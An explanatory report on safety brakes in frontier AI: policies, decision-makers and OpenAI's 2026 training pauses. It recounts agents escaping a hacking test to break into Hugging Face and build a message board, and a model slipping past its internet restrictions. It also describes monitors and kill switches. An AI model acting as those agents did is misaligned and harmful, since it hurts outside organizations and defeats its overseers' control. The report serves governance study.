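# Safety brakes on frontier AI: what can stop training or release, and who is responsible

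## What counts as a brake, and who can hold one

A safety brake on frontier AI is an arrangement that stops, delays or narrows the training, internal use or release of an advanced AI model when a stated condition is met. Most of these brakes are held by frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They started writing them down in September 2023, with the first policy that tied dangerous abilities to required protections. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organization that tests AI models.

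A brake holds back a particular model, training run or release until some further condition is met. Companies began to use brakes in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In November, Anthropic postponed the start of training on its next model to January. Neither company stopped AI development as a whole, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a general stop both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

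### Safeguards and reports

A safeguard makes misuse or unauthorized model behaviour less likely or less harmful while training or release continues. Examples include a filter that blocks answers about nerve agents and tight security around a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. A developer's safety stack is the full set of its safety measures, from model training to monitoring after release.

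METR found safeguards for deployed models in all twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment only, and Cohere had neither. The counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. METR also counted generously. It included NVIDIA among the eight because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though the policy doesn't specify when a pause is necessary.

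A missing safeguard is the usual reason to brake. The policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, requires a pause in further development of a model's capabilities if a required level of security is not reached. Some measures are borderline. Restricting a model to a short list of vetted customers counts as a brake here because it narrows the release. Monitoring by itself does not, because the work continues until a person or another system stops it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded monitoring scans a model's step-by-step reasoning, passes anything suspicious to an automated investigator and can page staff, using roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the output it watches.

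Reports are even further from being a brake, because they might lead someone to act but don't require anyone to. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The duty ends when the office receives the summary. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release, doesn't require anyone to act either.

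### The six parts of a brake

- A measurement: a test score, an alert from a monitor, a security review, or anything else that tells people what the model can do or has done.
- A trigger, meaning the result at which the brake should engage. Often this is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards or halt.
- A person or body that decides. For very fast brakes an automatic rule may stand in for the person.
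- A means of stopping: withheld approval, revoked access, or an emergency stop (often called a kill switch) that halts a running model within seconds or minutes.
- A condition for restarting.
- An outside check, so that somebody who does not answer to the people running the project can see whether the other parts worked.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from aviation and nuclear power to pair each measure of danger with a measure of control. In its fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must keep security at a set level to hold a defined economic risk under 1% per year. If the developer cannot reach that level, it pauses development. The scheme is attractive because it starts with a tolerable level of risk and derives the thresholds from it. Its weakness, as Campos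 and colleagues concede, is that nobody yet has a reliable way to convert a benchmark score into a yearly probability of damage.

A trigger can be clear even without that link. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of practices from the early days of these policies, recommended observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability fell short of this in July. It requires a model to find zero-day exploits (ways to use flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels". In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), one expert told Fortune that it was unclear whether the exploits in the Hugging Face break-in qualified.

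A threshold that is clear and that anyone can check may still be lenient. xAI's policy, as METR excerpts it, allows deployment if the model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK is below 1 in 2, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time on that test would pass.

Tests can also miss risks. OpenAI treats any one-time capability test as a lower bound, since better tools and prompts may later get more out of the same model. The UK government's answer was to add a buffer by setting the alarm below the level of capability that causes concern. This helps with abilities someone thought to test for, but it would not have helped when an internal trial of a long-running OpenAI model revealed failures that the company's existing tests did not cover. Staff paused access anyway, so a brake can work without a preset trigger if people have the authority and courage to use it.

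### Where in a model's life a brake can act

The earliest point for a brake is before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's delay came at this point. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the security and safety standards it wants in place before training starts, and that no incident prompted the decision. Campos and colleagues favour doing most of the work on risk before pretraining, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because release-date pressure is still far off. Once pretraining has produced capable weights, a thief can copy them, and deleting the developer's own copy would not remove the stolen one.

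In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how those attempts score. Many tasks involve tools such as a code interpreter, so a model in training can already act on things outside itself. A developer can halt a run and restore an earlier saved version of the model, but cannot take back a message that the model has sent to an outside system.

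Evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, overlaps with training and continues after it. The model's usual refusals would hide what it can do, so testers often need a version without them, which creates a particular hazard. The July break-in started in a test environment. A brake at this stage can stop the test early or cut off its network access, but it can't undo an intrusion into another company's systems.

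The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model, whether or not it is later released. OpenAI's trial of the long-running model was an internal deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that between pausing access and restoring it in limited form, the company built new evaluations from the failures, gave the model further alignment training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. Code that a model wrote during internal use stays in the company's systems until someone finds and removes it.

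These middle stages used to get less attention than release. Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, three had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described strengthening safeguards across all stages of training, because developing and testing a capable model internally carries its own risks.

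The brake at release is a release gate, which requires a decision based on stated evidence before more people may use the model. The evidence may take the form of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a given activity is safe enough to go ahead. How much a developer can undo afterwards depends on the kind of release. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer controls inference (running the model to produce output) and can switch it off, though users keep the answers they already have. A developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them, and users may be able to strip out the safeguards. The UK government therefore advised small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones.

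After release, new evidence can still justify a brake. Usage logs may show real attacks, or someone may find a way to get much more out of the model than the original tests did. The developer can then limit access or return to an earlier version. Either step will hurt customers who have built products on the model, so the UK government suggested warning them that they might lose some access. If the developer has published the model's weights, it has no brake left at this stage.

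### Who can do what

Research, safety and security teams run the tests, read the alerts and normally have the technical ability to stop a job. Policies are often vague about whether these teams also have permission to do so.

Above them, many companies have a named safety officer or an advisory group. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and can find that safeguards are insufficient. These people mostly make recommendations. Campos and colleagues partly defend that arrangement. They want the executive who runs the risk process to be separate from the managers who take the risks, so that the adviser has no product to defend. The drawback is that the adviser can be overruled.

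Executives usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides on deployment and may accept any remaining risk. Executive officers or their delegates give final approval at Microsoft, and senior leadership does at Amazon. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. The one clear exception in METR's excerpts is Naver, where the board or its risk committee decides.

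A board committee oversees more often than it decides. It can question executives and demand a review, and its position lets it look beyond the next launch. But it depends on what executives tell it, and it tends to learn about fast-moving problems late.

Outside evaluators test models or safeguards with some independence from the developer. Embedded evaluators do this from inside the company, with access to staff and internal systems, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with some. An auditor, working under a contract or a law, checks whether the developer followed stated rules. Evaluators and auditors can find that a brake failed to engage, but they normally can't engage it themselves unless a contract or statute requires their approval before the developer can continue.

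A regulator's legal powers may range from receiving documents to forbidding a release. In the United States, the stronger powers were still proposals in August 2026, when lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Amodei's outline for legislation in November would let regulators block training, internal deployment and commercial releases where they judge the risk unacceptable.

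In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks whether companies should hold their own brakes at all. He accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection has force wherever the person who decides whether to stop would also bear the losses from stopping, as the same executive does under most of the policies above. Amodei's November outline would address part of the objection by giving a regulator the power to say no, but this remains only a proposal until a legislature adopts something like it.

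### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer is partway through RL on a new model. Its policy requires training to stop if the model reaches 60% on a set of hacking tasks, unless the weights are on an isolated cluster and a monitor covers every run. The cluster is ready, but the monitor covers only about half the runs. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the model scores 63% on a scheduled test.

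The engineer on call suspects noise and repeats the test, which now gives 58%. The policy does not specify which result counts, so she could run the test a third time while training continues. This is the first point where the brake can be delayed.

Suppose she takes the higher score seriously. She can stop the run, but stopping it is expensive and nobody has told her she may. Something similar happened at OpenAI in September 2026. A monitor detected a research model reaching an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

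The hypothetical engineer calls the head of safety, who convenes the advisory group on Sunday. The group recommends a halt. The chief executive, with a launch six weeks away, proposes to extend the monitor while training continues. This would replace the brake with a safeguard, though it may look like a compromise. A policy that lets the chief executive accept remaining risk may allow it.

Suppose he agrees to halt, and the infrastructure team stops the main run but misses two smaller ones that started from an earlier copy of the model and were on nobody's list. A central stop system can catch such runs if every job has to register with it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built. A person or a monitoring system marks a job as stopped, and the stop system then gives the job no further output.

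A board committee receives a memo. An outside evaluator concludes from the logs that 63% was the sounder result, but her contract only entitles her to report that. The chief executive wants to restart now that the monitor covers 90% of runs. The policy requires it to cover every run, so someone has to hold him to the policy or change it. The regulator learns of the episode eleven weeks later from a quarterly summary.

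Much of the danger in this story comes from letting the model keep training while people confer. The company could reverse that default, so that a test score over the line stops the run until somebody signs off on resuming it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use the same presumption in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, where a system is treated as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The reversal costs money, since a noisy test would now and then idle a large cluster for nothing. But if a committee was slow to decide, people would have more time to examine the model before it trained any further.

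Six questions locate the weak points in any such arrangement, whether a company or a legislature designed it:

- What triggers the brake?
- Who detects the trigger?
- Who decides to stop?
- Who carries the decision out, and by what means?
- Who can overrule it?
- What allows work to restart?

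## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise to pause and its revision

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, restates the central promise as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company has measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If the measures weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower one that depends on what its competitors are doing.

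The revision matters beyond Anthropic because other companies had copied the policy's design. Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the revision that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks also became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

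### How the promise worked

The RSP paired dangerous abilities with protections. Anthropic grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which had a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft of the model's weights. ASL-2 was the baseline. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic had four capability thresholds that called for more:

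- CBRN-3 (the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. Anthropic would then need both ASL-3 standards, which aim to stop misuse and theft by attackers other than states.
- CBRN-4. The model can substantially boost the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4.
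- AI R&D-4 (research and development). The model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals its developer did not intend.
- AI R&D-5. The model can dramatically speed up the rate at which AI systems scale. This required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states.

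Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and everything above it largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what such models would require. So at the two upper thresholds, it was promising not to proceed without protections it hadn't yet worked out. It set no threshold for hacking and only listed it among the abilities to investigate.

The policy required a full round of tests once a model showed a jump equivalent to four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Staff had to show that the model was far enough below the thresholds. If they could not, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Under this rule, a developer with one result above a threshold and one below it would have to treat the model as above it.

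If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the passages that METR excerpts allowed Anthropic to use a stopgap instead of halting at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve one, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, if it gave the same level of assurance. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the gap was in security. The pause in training applied to the next model. Anthropic would monitor any model in pretraining, and if its capabilities matched or exceeded those of the model it could not secure, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic would also have to establish that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

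Anthropic's staff supplied the evidence for these decisions in a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decisions and then shared them with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an outside body that chooses some of the board's members. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them, two roles that are hard for one person to combine.

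### Decisions under the old policy

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the models it judged to need them. To meet the deployment standard, it had built classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. This is the clearest success of the original policy, because it gave staff a reason to finish the safeguards before a launch.

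In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals) than through theft. The reasoning may well be right, but relaxing a standard in the month when the company has to meet it still looks awkward.

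On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. A strict reader of the rule on unclear results might have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold. Even then, Anthropic could have continued if it had ASL-3 security and the written case about misaligned goals.

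Anthropic also disclosed smaller failures. In October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and staff had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better, but it also loosened the rules by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the buffer with a more general requirement.

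### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision. Four small revisions followed, the last of which, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One industry recommendation applies once AI can automate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. A developer should then be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from the model in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

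Anthropic's own plans are easier to meet. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, and will extend them to more uses once a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new ones. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other safety work, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but will publicly grade itself against.

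Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

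If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

Much depends on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic ties to automated AI research. A model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate so far, automation is a plausible main cause, and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Twice that rate means fitting two such years into one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

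Version 3.4 added that the second test isn't met when AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles hold overall progress steady. A company could therefore hand much of its research to its models without meeting the test.

These definitions leave two large gaps. First, a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pandemic weapon would not trigger a required delay unless it also met the test for automated research. Second, neither commitment applies when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, which is when a company has the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since both commitments require clear or strong evidence about competitors, it can proceed without that information.

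Anthropic may still choose to pause. It made this explicit in version 3.1 after readers asked, and now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This does not meet the first section's definition of a brake, because no stated condition obliges anyone to act.

### Risk Reports and who now decides

Most of what Anthropic added concerns disclosure. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report covering all its public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. Each report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30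 days of Anthropic deciding that the model poses significantly higher risks.

Subject experts inside the company draft the report, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy. The board and the trust learn promptly of both the decision and the internal criticism.

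An exception applies if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then both approve the report, and Anthropic must explain what it knows about its rivals and how this affected its reasoning. This is the strongest check in the new policy, and it applies where competition is likely to distort judgement. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, so the officer may in practice decide whether a case rests largely on marginal risk.

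Only some reports require outside review. Anthropic must seek it when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, and since version 3.2 it approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers get a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They may publish anything except confidential details. They can't block anything, and a model may already be in use when their comments arrive. When version 3.0 came out, Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

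Staff can see somewhat more than outsiders. At least 200 employees receive each report unredacted, and anyone on staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. If the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the recipients include a board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The board can also change the policy itself, in consultation with the trust, if the chief executive and the officer propose a change. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the public might get no advance notice of the next revision.

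### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's first reason for the revision is that the risk was hard to measure. Once its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The results of a large trial it supported, which involved real laboratory work, were inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one, which weakened the case for action, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

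Anthropic also expected that some protections at its upper levels would be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A report from RAND, an American research institute, concludes that a level of security meant to withstand the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

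The old policy already required Anthropic to assume the worst when test results were unclear. The measurement problem alone therefore can't justify dropping the promise, and the case for doing so depends mainly on the argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a serious argument, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could make it.

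In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new document to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but says its basic design principle is flexibility.

A harsher criticism is that a promise was never a brake if a company can drop it once competition makes it hard to keep. This seems basically right for the upper thresholds. Anthropic had not specified the protections it was promising to wait for, and by its own account it gave up the promise before facing the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals continued. The criticism goes too far at ASL-3, where the policy made safeguards a condition of release and Anthropic built them, although it also reports that their cost was reasonable. Its list of the policy's successes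 includes better safeguards and imitation by other companies and governments, but no pause. Outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if a rival had been six months ahead.

In Anthropic's defence, announcing the change early was better than keeping a promise it expected to break. Outsiders can plan around a commitment they know is weak. But Anthropic could have kept the promise until it had to choose, and then publicly asked its board for an exemption. The rule on marginal risk preserves part of that idea.

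### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI had added a provision about rivals to its policy ten months earlier. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases the risk of such harm through existing routes and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability opens a new route to such harm and needs safeguards during development as well. Under the framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

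The clause on competitors covers the case where another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could adjust the safeguards that it requires in that area of capability, but only if all of the following hold:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
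- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to validate this claim.

OpenAI's 2025 text is stricter than Anthropic's policy when a company doesn't know how its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its requirements in place unless it can confirm that a rival has fallen short. Anthropic has to delay only once it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or well protected, so without that evidence it has no duty to delay.

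It has weaknesses of its own. OpenAI assesses the overall risk itself, and a promise to be more protective than a careless rival may not mean much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to acknowledge the change publicly doesn't apply to this ordinary judgement.

Other companies also use comparisons. G42 presumes that a model is below its danger thresholds if it does worse on relevant public tests than an outside model already found to be safely below them. Google DeepMind may accept security that matches that of similar models. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against each other, standards could weaken across the group. Each reduction could look reasonable on its own because another developer had already made it.

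### How other companies' policies compare

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies found that nine had capability thresholds and nine stated when or how often the company would test, but only seven expressed an intention to draw out a model's full ability during tests. This matters for any promise to halt, because a model can cross a threshold unnoticed if the tests underestimate it. Some of the triggers were concrete. Magic, a developer of coding models, would have to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored over 50% on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench, and would halt development if the tests weren't ready.

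METR recorded whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues, writing for the risk-management organization SaferAI, also graded how fully and firmly each company had committed. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and marked down phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three areas, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

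The scores were low. The table below sets them beside METR's finding on whether a company had conditions for halting development.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Yes |
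| Amazon | 18% | 21% | No |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | No |

The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, so methods already existed to close much of the gap, at least in governance.

The governance criteria are the most relevant to who can stop a model's training or release. Most companies had written down how they would decide whether a model may proceed, but had given hardly anyone the job of objecting. They did best on go/no-go rules, which set out who makes that decision and on what basis. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%, and Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%. Named risk owners, the people answerable for a particular risk, were much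 rarer. Microsoft led with 75%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Only G42 had a proper management committee for risk (90%), and nine companies scored zero. Anthropic was the only company with a substantial score for an executive risk officer, and OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group. Seven companies had no internal audit of AI risk in their policies.

This also affects how to read the "Yes" entries in the table's last column. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept discretion over steps like pausing, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

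There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the rating, and are based on practices that other industries have had decades to develop. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The study also rates what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a clearly stated but lenient threshold can score well. Other raters have ranked the companies differently. The AI Lab Watch project, which looks at more than the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while this study gave them almost equal scores.

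Anthropic's first place also doesn't apply to its new policy, because Stelling and colleagues finished their work before version 3.0 appeared. Under their method, the conditional promises to delay would probably lower the policy's score, while the board's approval of marginal-risk cases and the new rules on outside review would probably raise it. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

All twelve companies in METR's comparison had provisions for updating their policies. Such a fast-changing field makes updates necessary, but an update can remove a trigger as easily as make it more precise. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its policy or weakening it unless the company keeps a log of its changes and gives reasons. Anthropic keeps such a log. xAI's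 draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

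## OpenAI's training pauses after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, which came second in that rating, stopped some training and internal use of its models after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and stopped more in September after a model in training got onto the internet. The earlier pause was the first time OpenAI had held back any of its development over safety, as Forlini reported. During the later pause, OpenAI published guidelines that let a large RL run continue only after staff have written down why it is safe.

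### The July incident

In July OpenAI was testing agents (AI models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Researchers later discovered that the agents had also built themselves a message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

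According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack had been over for a week by then, so it was too late for any decision at OpenAI to limit the damage.

OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded activity through the monitoring system it expanded after the incident, to estimate how much earlier an alarm could have come. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system knowing what had happened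 in July, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of failure would be.

Months earlier, two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

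In a post on 18 August, OpenAI conceded part of the employees' point. It said its monitoring had focused on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every training run or inference job that used tools.

### What stopped in July and August

OpenAI's first step, immediately after the incident, was to stop frontier models in its research clusters from running any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Other research jobs could continue. Because the halt applied only to research clusters, it did not affect customers' use of released models.

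OpenAI lifted this halt in stages. It restored a narrower and more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. This was sensible, because a delay in clearing one risky job doesn't create pressure to clear the others. But OpenAI gave no dates for the process and didn't publish the standard each job had to meet.

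OpenAI next paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Other work continued while OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post of 1 September, says that the pause covered "certain frontier training", including some for its unreleased model Astra, and that smaller-scale work followed under stricter controls. Neither post gives the pause's start and end dates. OpenAI had told reporters early in August that it was pausing some work, but it described the two-week pause publicly only on 18 August, after it had ended.

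OpenAI held its largest planned RL run for longer. In the meantime, it trained and tested at smaller scale to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. It started the large run again on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra or hacking research had also been on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research.

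It is harder to say what triggered the pauses, because the Hugging Face incident and a finding about Astra came within weeks of each other. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the safeguards that its policy requires at that level. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", yet *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Most likely, the incident caused the halt on tools and the two-week pause, while the finding about Astra tightened the conditions for restarting.

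The posts don't name the people who made these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (2025), the company's leadership makes decisions on safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, took part in the August briefing. Employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. It's reasonable to assume that executives also decided on the pauses, but it's unclear which executives did.

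OpenAI also gives little detail about why the large run could restart. It says the run resumed after "new safety and security requirements were put in place", but it doesn't describe a test that the models or the safeguards had to pass.

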